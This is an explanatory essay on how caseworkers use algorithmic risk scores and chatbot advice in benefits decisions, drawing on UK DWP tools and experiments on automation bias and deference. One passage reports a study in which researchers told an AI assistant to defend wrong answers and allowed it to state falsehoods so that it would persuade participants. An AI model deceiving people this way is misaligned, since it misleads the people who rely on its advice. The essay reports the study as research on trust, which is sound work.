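# Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decisions: Caseworker Discretion, Performance Targets and Deference to Model Advice

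## How a model's recommendation enters a caseworker's decision

Human oversight of algorithmic decisions means having a person review a computer model's recommendation before it affects anyone. Public agencies and insurers rely on it widely. A model estimates, for example, the chance that a benefit claim is fraudulent or the number of days of nursing care a patient will need, and a caseworker then makes the decision. Caseworkers here include benefits officers, child-welfare screeners, employment advisers and insurance care coordinators. The recommendation may be a score, a predicted quantity, a suggested action or a written answer.

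When a model advises a caseworker, she nearly always enters the final decision herself, and agencies usually say that she is still the one who decides. Whether she is depends on her discretion, meaning her freedom, under the rules and in practice, to choose among outcomes. Other people widen or narrow that discretion at several points, some before she opens the file.

### One claim, from form to file

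In an invented case, Peter Hale, a warehouse worker with irregular shifts, has to renew his monthly housing benefit. He sends in his payslips, and a clerk enters his income for March as £1,940, against £1,300 in a normal month. The extra £640 is back pay that his employer had owed him since the winter. The form has a single box for monthly income, so the system has no record of why his income rose. A caseworker who can open the original payslips can find the reason there. If her screen shows only the clerk's figures, she has no information about Hale that the model lacks, and therefore little basis for rejecting its recommendation.

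Overnight, the model compares Hale's record with past claims whose outcomes the agency knows and returns a score of 0.72, an estimated 72% chance that the agency is overpaying him. If the score is well calibrated, about 72 of every 100 claims with that score are overpaid and the other 28 are correct. The caseworker cannot tell from the score which group Hale's claim belongs to.

Somebody also has to decide how high a score must be before the office acts on it. Let *p* be the probability of overpayment, *L* the loss from paying a claim that the office should have stopped, and *H* the harm from stopping a claim that it should have paid. Stopping the claim is better on average only if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means that *p* must exceed *H* / (*H* + *L*). If an agency counts the two errors as equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and Hale loses his benefit, but if it counts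 a wrongful stop as three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75 and he keeps it. The threshold reflects a judgement about whose losses matter more, and caseworkers seldom set it, even though a lower threshold gives them more files to handle.

What happens by default to a flagged claim matters because busy people leave defaults alone. If payment stops automatically, a caseworker who does nothing has gone along with the model, whereas if payment continues until someone stops it, her inaction favours the claimant. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, used to suspend payments automatically on accounts that its fraud-detection software had flagged as suspicious. Big Issue reported in January 2024 that the DWP had dropped the policy after feedback from claimants and elected representatives.

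In Hale's office the threshold is 0.6 and a flag only opens a review. His caseworker, Ruth Amis, finds the file in her queue the next morning. Her screen might show the bare number, a red banner reading "high risk", or the main factor behind the score, a 49% rise in his income. The main factor gives her something to check. Whether she sees the score before or after forming her own view of the file also matters.

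Such details differ in another DWP tool, which scans about 2 million messages a month that claimants write to their case managers in an online journal. It looks for signs of urgency, such as a risk of harm. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), the program searches for certain words and phrases, multiplies them by weights to estimate the probability that a message is urgent, and flags the message if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The flag is marked as coming from the model, so case managers can tell it from a colleague's. Staff can add their own flag when the model misses an urgent message, and the department can use these flags when it retrains the program. DWP's official published record for the tool states that an agent always determines the next steps.

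Amis telephones Hale, hears about the back pay, asks for a letter from the employer and keeps paying the benefit. Her decision is a departure, a final decision that differs from the recommendation. To record it, she has to enter an override, the formal step that registers a departure in the system. In one office this takes a click, but in another she must pick a reason from a list that may not include hers, write a paragraph and wait for a supervisor's approval, whereas agreeing with the recommendation takes a second.

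At the end of the month, Amis's supervisor receives a report showing that Amis overrode 14 of her 60 flags and that her colleagues averaged 6 overrides. The report does not show how many of the 14 were correct, though the supervisor can find out by opening a few of the files. If the supervisor instead treats the number as a fault and tells her so, Amis will probably override less in April, regardless of how much discretion the official rules give her.

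### Why agencies keep a person in the process

Hale's back pay illustrates the most practical reason. Models use only recorded facts, but a case can depend on an unrecorded fact that a person could learn by making a phone call.

Fairness to the individual is a separate reason, and it would still apply if the data improved. A score describes how people with similar records turned out, but someone who stands to lose an income can reasonably ask for a decision based on their own actions and a hearing before it takes effect. The drawback is that two caseworkers may treat the same facts differently, which is one of the problems agencies hope a model will fix.

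The third reason for keeping a person in place is legal responsibility. An official has to give reasons for a decision and defend it on appeal, and European data protection law restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Lawyers use the term "meaningful human involvement" for the real influence a person must have over a decision for it not to count as automated. DWP committed itself to "meaningful human input" in a 2025 answer to a member of parliament, which Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* reproduces. An agency can keep a person in place for this reason without caring much about the first two, and a worker who merely confirms flags may then appear to meet the legal requirement.

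### Frontline discretion and the designers of systems

Concern about how caseworkers use their discretion is much older than the models. The classic account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, which studies teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. Lipsky argued that these officials make policy as well as carry it out, because their individual decisions add up to the policy that citizens experience. Legislators write general and often conflicting rules, and supervisors cannot watch each encounter, so workers have to decide what the rules mean for the person in front of them.

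Lipsky acknowledged that frontline workers have too many clients and too little time, and that they cope by rationing their attention and falling back on routines, which can include stereotypes about who deserves help. Amis's discretion lets her listen to Hale, but it would also let her act on a dislike of him.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that software was moving this discretion to the people who design the system. They described a shift first to a "screen-level" bureaucracy, in which officials still handle cases but work through templates on a computer, and then to a "system-level" one, in which the computer settles routine cases and officials hardly touch them. In a system-level agency, discretion passes to those who turn a statute into code, choose the data fields and set the thresholds. Bovens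 and Zouridis drew on agencies handling student grants and traffic fines, and their argument is strongest for this kind of high-volume work with rules that programmers could write down.

Amis can reverse the model's result for Hale, but she can't help a claimant whose record never crossed the threshold and so never reached her queue, or add a box for back pay to the form. A designer's decision applies to every claim, while a caseworker's mistake affects one household.

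### Agreement, departure and the four outcomes

A recommendation is right if the recommended action is the one the full facts and the rules would support, and wrong otherwise. The worker can agree with it or depart from it in either case.

| | Worker agrees | Worker departs |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | The decision is correct, whether or not the worker checked the file | The worker introduces an error |
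| **Recommendation is wrong** | The tool's error reaches the claimant | The worker corrects the error |

Agreement is any final decision that matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. Deference is agreement that comes from the recommendation itself rather than the worker's own reading of the case. A test for deference would change the recommendation in Hale's case from "stop" to "pay", leave the rest of the file the same, and check whether the decision changes too. An office cannot run that test on a live claim, so researchers use experiments. Deference is harmless and saves time when the tool is right.

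Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, causes harm in the lower left cell. It takes two forms. A worker may act on wrong advice, as Amis would have done by stopping Hale's benefit because of the flag. She may also miss what the tool did not flag. If a claimant in danger writes to a case manager in words that are not on the program's list, the message is not marked urgent, and a case manager who has come to rely on the marks may leave it until last. According to DWP's record, staff still review unflagged messages as part of ordinary work, but this guards against the problem only if they read them in time.

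Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. It belongs in the upper right cell. Identifying it requires comparing the results of a caseworker's decisions over many cases with what the tool alone would have achieved, because even a careful caseworker will sometimes be wrong to override the tool.

Selective adherence spans the categories in the table. It means following advice that fits one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes, and ignoring advice that doesn't. Suppose a caseworker accepts 90 of 100 fraud flags on foreign claimants and 50 of 100 on British claimants whose files are no different. Her overall agreement rate is 70%, which looks like healthy independence and hides the discrimination.

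Offices can easily fill in the columns of the table because their software logs every override, but the rows are much harder, as DWP's model for screening Universal Credit advances shows. These advances are repayable sums that new claimants can request before their first regular payment. DWP's transparency record describes the model as a supervised machine learning classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from past examples with known labels. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the highest-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. Over three years staff rejected about 7,000 of the requests that the model had flagged, while the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. Staff agreed with the model in all 7,000 of those cases, so the rate at which they departed from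 its advice can't be calculated without the number of flagged requests they approved.

The department has told Parliament that the model is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. Even a threefold gain can leave most flags wrong. If 5 in 100 requests in the control group were high-risk, about 15 in 100 flagged requests would be, and the other 85 applicants would depend on the caseworker to notice the mistake.

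To check the model for bias, DWP compared its referrals with staff's decisions on them. Claimants aged 35 and over were more likely to be referred, but staff were less likely to find those referrals correct. Non-UK nationals were also more likely to be referred, and staff rejected their requests at the same rate as those of UK nationals. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as it expected and promised to retrain it. The result for age suggests that staff were exercising some judgement, since pure deference would have produced no such gap. The result for nationality is harder to interpret. Equal rejection rates could mean that the flags were equally accurate for both groups, or that staff were too ready to confirm flags on non-UK nationals. Staff decisions are a sound test of the model only to the extent that the model has not influenced them.

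### Risk scores and written answers

DWP is now extending risk scoring to a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review. These reviews check that people are receiving the correct amount of Universal Credit, and may find an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson expect millions of claimants to go through one in the coming years (*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, 2026). In December 2024 a minister said in an answer that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select cases for review (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). By November 2026 it was testing an AI model for that purpose, with an assurance that staff would make all decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

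Four weeks before that report, the department had said in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The two statements are compatible, because a review is not a fraud investigation and a person decides whether one leads to the other. The caseworker has discretion over the outcome of a review, but the model influences who is reviewed, and being reviewed has its own consequences. A claimant has to produce documents and live with the uncertainty, and a caseworker who finds nothing wrong can end the review but cannot undo what the claimant has already gone through.

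Other new tools produce text. In May 2026 Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic on tools for caseworkers in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-assistance scheme. The first is the SNAP Policy Navigator, which uses Anthropic's language model Claude to answer questions about federal, state and county rules. A caseworker might ask how a change in a client's income affects the benefit and get a plain-language answer with cited sources and suggested next steps, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026). Jana Rhyu of Code for America said at the summit where the partners launched the project that the user "gets clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility", and that the decision stays with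 the caseworker. The partners also plan tools for reviewing eligibility documents and drafting letters to recipients, so the model would be used at both the start and the end of the process that Hale's claim went through.

Interpreting policy is closer to deciding a case than Rhyu's description implies. Once a caseworker knows the client's income and household size, the reading of the rule often settles the case, and the tool's suggested next steps come even closer to a decision. Citations help because she can check the answer against the regulation. They help less when she turned to the tool because the regulation was hard to follow, and the same article describes staff facing rising caseloads and constant rule changes. The tool also gives no score to override, so the case file may not show whether she copied its answer, even a mistaken one, or doubted it and applied the rule differently.

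When a rule could be read in two ways, caseworkers in different counties used to interpret it differently, which is the sort of policymaking Lipsky described. A tool that gives all of them the same reading makes their decisions more consistent. It also gives whoever selects and updates its source documents influence over thousands of cases they will never see.

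## How advice changes a worker's judgement

Ruth Amis, the caseworker in the invented housing-benefit example, saw a score of 0.72 on Peter Hale's claim and phoned him anyway. A caseworker who trusted the score more might have skipped the call, and one who distrusted every score would have gained nothing from the accurate ones. Researchers have tested both tendencies since the 1990s, and the results seem to conflict, because people follow bad advice in some experiments and reject good advice in others.

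### What a recommendation does to a judgement

A number on a screen can change an estimate through anchoring. People who see a number before estimating a quantity tend to give an estimate too close to that number, even if it is irrelevant. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

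A fraud score is some evidence about the claim, so Amis should adjust her judgement somewhat towards it. She would adjust too far if she saw the rise in Hale's income on the payslips and treated it as confirmation of the score, because the model has already used that fact and she would be counting it twice.

A recommendation can also cut short the search for evidence, as it would if Amis took 0.72 as a good enough answer and never rang Hale. The idea of automation bias comes from this kind of failure in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, and gave some of the participants a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong prompts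 even when accurate gauges in front of them showed something else. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, find two explanations in this literature, which are that people overestimate automated systems and that they avoid demanding mental work when they can.

Even a caseworker who still examines the evidence may interpret it to fit the model's advice. If an employer's letter in the file had no date, she would put the omission down to carelessness if the risk score were low, but might suspect forgery if a red banner read "high risk". This effect is hard to detect afterwards because she did examine the file and can give a reason for her decision.

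Finally, a recommendation may make a caseworker feel less responsible for the outcome. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite the engineer Mary Cummings's idea of a "moral buffer", the distance people feel from the consequences when they feel the automation is in charge. A caseworker who feels that the computer stopped Hale's benefit has less reason to worry about whether that was right. How responsible she feels also depends on who will ask her to account for the decision, which varies from office to office.

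### Measuring the effect of advice

Anchoring, a shorter search, slanted reading and a weaker sense of responsibility can all produce the same final decision, so researchers often measure their combined effect. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Amis reads Hale's file before she sees the score and puts the chance of overpayment at 30%. She then sees a score of 72% and revises her estimate to 51%. She has moved 21 of the 42 points between her first estimate and the score, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, and undefined if the advice equals her first estimate.

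A high weight on the model's advice can be justified. If Amis and the model are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, she should average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. If one is more accurate, the best weight on the advice is her error variance divided by the sum of both variances. With a typical error of 20 points for her and 10 for the model, that weight is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. If Amis stops payment whenever she thinks overpayment is more than 60% likely, Hale keeps his benefit at a weight of 0.5 but loses it at 0.8, which would take her estimate to about 64%.

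The measure requires a first estimate made before the person sees the advice, and people rarely record one when making real decisions. It also works better for quantities than for choices. For yes-or-no decisions and multiple-choice questions, researchers count how often people switch their answer, or give different advice to randomly chosen groups and compare the results.

### Right and wrong advice on benefit rules

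*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) compared random groups of this kind among 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for SNAP food assistance and at least a dozen other programmes. Government staff decide the applications, so a caseworker's mistake does harm before that decision, for instance when she tells an eligible client not to apply.

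The researchers first built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. They took the topics from federal data on errors in SNAP cases, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions. They drafted the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4 and had two experts in auditing SNAP cases confirm each answer. One question is whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older client may, but a younger one without a disability may not.

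Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 of these questions without Google or other tools. Thirty-one saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer, which appeared gradually as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and chosen which would be wrong, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

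Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20–25% expected from guessing. Average accuracy rose to 57% with a chatbot that was right 53–73% of the time, to 73% with one right 80–93% of the time, and to 76% with one right at least 96% of the time. Gains levelled off as the chatbot improved, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still gave the wrong answer 35% of the time.

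The researchers studied the effect of wrong suggestions using the 35 questions that at least some participants had seen with one. They classed questions as easy, medium or hard by how well the caseworkers who received no suggestions had done on them.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy (4)** | 75% correct | 85% | 30% |
| **Medium (11)** | 54% | 79% | 22% |
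| **Hard (20)** | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, about 75 of every 100 caseworkers knew the answer, but when given a wrong suggestion, about 45 of those 75 clearly deferred to it and did not answer correctly.

If a chatbot's suggestions are right with probability *a*, a caseworker's expected accuracy on an easy question is 0.85*a* + 0.30(1 − *a*). This exceeds the 0.75 she would achieve alone only if *a* is above about 0.8. The corresponding threshold is about 0.56 for medium questions and only about 0.17 for hard ones. The threshold for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them, but the pattern makes sense, since a caseworker who would otherwise be guessing has little to lose from a mediocre adviser. The chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76% of a smaller set when it had to reply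 in free text.

The calculation assumes that caseworkers follow good and bad chatbots equally often, which was roughly true. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it actually was was only 0.04. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

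More than a third of the participants failed a demanding attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, reasoning that real caseworkers are distracted too. Excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

The test supplied a suggestion with every question, but caseworkers in an office have to decide to ask for one, and many seldom do. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot in which Nava gave its chatbot to 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. Organisations that handled clients quickly used it more than those that worked with the same clients for long periods. Nava Labs, the company's research division, found that some caseworkers forgot the chatbot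 existed, some felt they already knew the answer, and others worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every reply.

The pilot did not establish whether the chatbot made the work easier. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot reduced the effort of learning the rules, but Chen and colleagues call their results on this inconclusive because the sample was small and few people completed the final survey. Both sources report a 40% improvement in accuracy. That figure comes from the randomised test, where accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points from 49%, a relative increase of roughly 40%.

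If caseworkers mainly ask the chatbot about rules they don't know, they are using it where it can help them most, but also where they are least able to recognise a wrong answer.

### Advice about people

Gosciak and colleagues also found that varying the age and gender of their imaginary clients made no significant difference to accuracy. However, their questions had correct answers in a rulebook, and choosing between people leaves more room for prejudice.

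Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021 to test whether people defer to algorithms in general or only when the advice fits a stereotype. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. The researchers told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

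Most participants trusted the written evaluation over the score. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did so when it came from consultants. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The second experiment also changed the lowest-scoring teacher's name for some participants. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed her when she had a typical Dutch surname and 12.3% when she was called El Amrani, a common Moroccan surname in the Netherlands. This is selective adherence, because participants gave the same score more weight against a member of a stereotyped minority. The evidence is modest. The difference was statistically significant only on the one-sided test that the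 researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.04), and it was no larger for the algorithm's scores than for the consultants'.

The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, had the opposite result. When an algorithm gave the advice, 4.8% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 8.6% when the consultants gave it. Among civil servants of Dutch descent, 5.0% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she did not. The survey went out in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm that took nationality into account to select benefit claims for checking, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality.

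Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that the scandal had made civil servants wary. A third of them named it when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was small and not significant. But the civil servants belonged to a survey panel linked to the government. Some may have given the answer that looked best, and the experiment can't separate this explanation from wariness.

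The absence of general automation bias is easier to understand. A pilot has to check other instruments to discover that an aid is faulty, whereas these participants had the contrary evidence on the same screen, in plain words. Pilots also use automation that is nearly always right, and most of the participants had no such experience. The experiments show that people did not favour an algorithm over a human adviser. They don't show how much advice from either source changed decisions, because every participant saw a score.

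An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre did include a group without advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In early 2023 they had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which a borrower chose how much to repay. They trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among other facts, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

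That summer, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between 12 pairs of these applicants, and earned more if the people they chose had performed well. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from the fair system, and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told those who saw grades which system had produced them, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

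The warning made no visible difference. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that the professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. They did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice.

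The generic system nevertheless changed who was successful. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women over men, and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic system, professionals discriminated against women and against Italians.

Advice that has little influence on each choice could still reverse a bias across many choices. The 477 people with the generic system made 5,724 choices in total. If the advice changed 5 in every 100, it would change about 286 decisions, nearly all in favour of men. A caseworker could honestly say that she usually makes up her own mind and still be part of this pattern.

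The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. The fair system did not remove their prejudices, and the generic one did not make those prejudices more influential.

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, and when the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They believed they were better than an AI system at judging individual circumstances, but they wanted guidance on when to override one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance. The interviews suggest that, apart from anchoring or laziness, a worker may agree with a recommendation because she thinks it is what her employer wants, though 13 volunteers can't show how common these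 views are.

### Learning whether to trust the adviser

The interviewees also complained that nobody told them how their decisions, or the system's, had turned out. Such feedback could change how much they trust the system, since two sets of experiments suggest that people's trust in algorithms is high until they see them fail. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

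The question arises again with language models because they can generate arguments for their answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how long people would go on believing an assistant that always gave bad advice. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at that size, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each.

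The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend and allowed it to say false things. In the first four conversations, it always defended the right answer for some participants and the wrong answer for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did. The table gives the percentage who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

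| Participant's confidence and assistant's record | Correct answers shown | Correct answers not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsure; assistant always right so far** | 95% | 90% |
| **Unsure; assistant always wrong so far** | 61% | 89% |
| **Confident and correct; assistant always right so far** | 67% | 38% |
| **Confident and correct; assistant always wrong so far** | 21% | 48% |

The upper two rows come from two experiments with about 120 students each, and the lower two from a third with 420, in which the assistant's last answer was always wrong. Participants who learned the correct answers trusted a bad assistant much less than a good one. For those who didn't, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. At least in the second experiment, people who never saw the answers said afterwards that the bad assistant had been wrong more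 often than the good one, but they had relied on it just as much.

Conversation added to the effect. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation with the assistant adopted its answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line statement of it. A caseworker may therefore find a chatbot's mistaken advice harder to reject than a mistaken score. In a fourth experiment, which gave all participants the correct answers, AI advisers persuaded people in 83% of conversations and human advisers in 65%.

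These assistants were meant to persuade, which an office tool normally isn't, and no agency would keep a tool that was wrong every time. The results on feedback are still relevant to casework, because caseworkers often learn late, or never, whether a decision was right. If a caseworker follows bad advice and wrongly stops a benefit, and the claimant doesn't appeal, she won't learn from her later work that the advice was bad.

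### Why the results conflict

A person can show automation bias and algorithm aversion at once. Suppose a caseworker accepts 70% of her tool's suggestions but can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones, as many caseworkers in Los Angeles apparently couldn't. If the tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, she accepts 7 of its 10 wrong suggestions and rejects 27 of its 90 right ones. A researcher would report that she trusts the tool too much after studying only the wrong suggestions, or too little after comparing her accuracy with the tool's.

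The difficulty of a decision affects how much a worker relies on advice and how much she loses by relying on it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, assistants persuaded 84% of participants on questions they were unsure about, and 42% on questions they had answered correctly with great confidence. The Dutch participants had an easy task in this sense, because they could see from a written evaluation which teacher was performing badly.

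Expertise protects people when they know the answer to the question at hand. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that people who were 50% confident were almost as easy to talk into a false answer as a true one. At 90% confidence, the true answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. General experience protects people less reliably. It hardly helped the Los Angeles caseworkers, and in experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore, professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

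Feedback led people away from a good model in the 2015 study and away from a bad assistant in the 2026 study, because in both they reacted to visible errors. That reaction was right when the adviser was always wrong, but a mistake when the adviser was imperfect and still better than they were. To judge a tool more accurately, people need to compare its record with their own over many cases. They can sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without any feedback, as Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 when participants used advice to estimate the dates of historical events. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, but Jones and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's fluent explanation can conceal an equally bad answer.

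The experiments also differ in whether people answered before they saw the advice. Participants in the Jones experiments answered first, and most still abandoned their answer when they were unsure. The Los Angeles caseworkers, the Dutch participants and the Joint Research Centre's professionals saw the advice together with the case. Some may have changed their minds, while others may never have formed a view of their own. None of these studies varied only the order, so they can't show how much deciding first would help.

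### What the experiments leave out

Random assignment lets these studies show that advice caused a change in judgement, which records from a real office rarely can. They are much less informative about paid casework, partly because bad advice may be much rarer there. In the Los Angeles study, the chatbot at its lowest setting made 21 errors in 45 questions, and the Dutch participants faced a suspicious score straight away, whereas a caseworker may see hundreds of sound recommendations before a bad one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect long experience with a reliable system to make people defer more, but a half-hour test can't confirm this.

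Participants also could not gather more evidence. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question and had no client to telephone. Amis found the fact that decided Hale's case outside the file, which took time she could have spent on other claims. An experiment that shows participants the contrary evidence can test whether they weigh it properly, but not whether they would have looked for it.

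The experiments also differed from casework in their consequences. No real claimant lost an income, and the Joint Research Centre paid its professionals for choosing well, whereas a caseworker's salary seldom depends on whether her decisions prove correct. No supervisor counted how often participants departed from the advice. Disagreeing with the advice took no more effort than agreeing with it in any of the experiments, but Amis has to record an override.

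## How often caseworkers follow the tool in real offices

Offices log overrides but seldom learn which recommendations were wrong, so they usually have only the agreement rate. Ruth Amis overrode 14 of her 60 flags, which gives her a rate of 77%. A rate close to 100% could mean that staff defer to the tool or that the tool is nearly always right.

### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Two hypothetical benefit offices, in Ashby and Barton, each handle 1,000 cases with a tool that recommends paying or stopping a claim. Caseworkers in each office override 50 recommendations, so both offices report 95% agreement. But the tool is wrong 50 times in Ashby, where caseworkers catch every error, and 200 times in Barton, where they catch 10.

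| | Ashby | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations** | 50 | 200 |
| **Wrong recommendations overridden** | 50 | 10 |
| **Right recommendations overridden** | 0 | 40 |
| **Agreement rate** | 95% | 95% |
| **Wrong final decisions** | 0 | 230 |

Barton's caseworkers overrode 5% of the tool's wrong recommendations (10 of 200) and 5% of its right ones (40 of 800), the same rates they would have reached on average by picking files at random. They let 190 of the tool's errors through and added 40 of their own, so they made 30 more mistakes than if they had accepted every recommendation.

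The agreement rate combines three quantities. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that staff override, and *k* the share of right ones that they keep:

agreement rate = (1 − *w*) × *k* + *w* × (1 − *c*)

The agreement rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 in Ashby and 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.95 in Barton. If agreement in either office rose to 98% next year, it might be because the designers had improved the tool or because the caseworkers had stopped checking it.

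Even the 190 errors that Barton missed don't prove deference, because a caseworker might read the file carefully and still make the same mistake as the model.

### Better measures and the data they need

Some measures test whether staff override the right cases, and others test whether the tool changes their decisions at all.

| Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|
| **Share of wrong recommendations that staff override** | The recommendation, the final decision and a reliable finding of the correct answer, including for cases where staff agreed |
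| **Share of right recommendations that staff keep** | The same |
| **Jump in decisions at a score threshold** | Exact scores and decisions for many cases just above and just below the threshold |
| **Change since the tool arrived** | Decisions from before the tool, with scores calculated afterwards for those old cases |
| **Difference when staff cannot see the score** | Decisions on similar cases with and without a visible score, ideally assigned at random |
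| **Response to faulty scores** | The score that staff saw and the score that the tool should have produced |

An office can estimate the two shares at the top of the table by having experts re-examine a random sample of files without seeing the tool's recommendations. The sample has to include cases where staff agreed with the tool. If Barton re-examined only its 50 overrides, it would learn that 40 were mistaken but nothing about the 190 wrong recommendations its staff accepted. The sample also has to be large, because in an office like Ashby, where the tool is wrong 5% of the time, 200 files would contain only about 10 wrong recommendations.

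Researchers can measure a jump in caseworkers' decisions at a score threshold without knowing which decisions were correct. Suppose the software puts a red banner on every claim that scores 0.70 or more. Claims at 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly alike, so if caseworkers stop 30% of claims just below the threshold and 50% just above it, the banner probably caused the difference. This reasoning fails if another rule starts at the same score, such as a requirement for a supervisor's approval, or if staff can adjust the data to move a claim across the threshold. The result also applies only near the threshold, since caseworkers might treat a claim at 0.95 quite differently.

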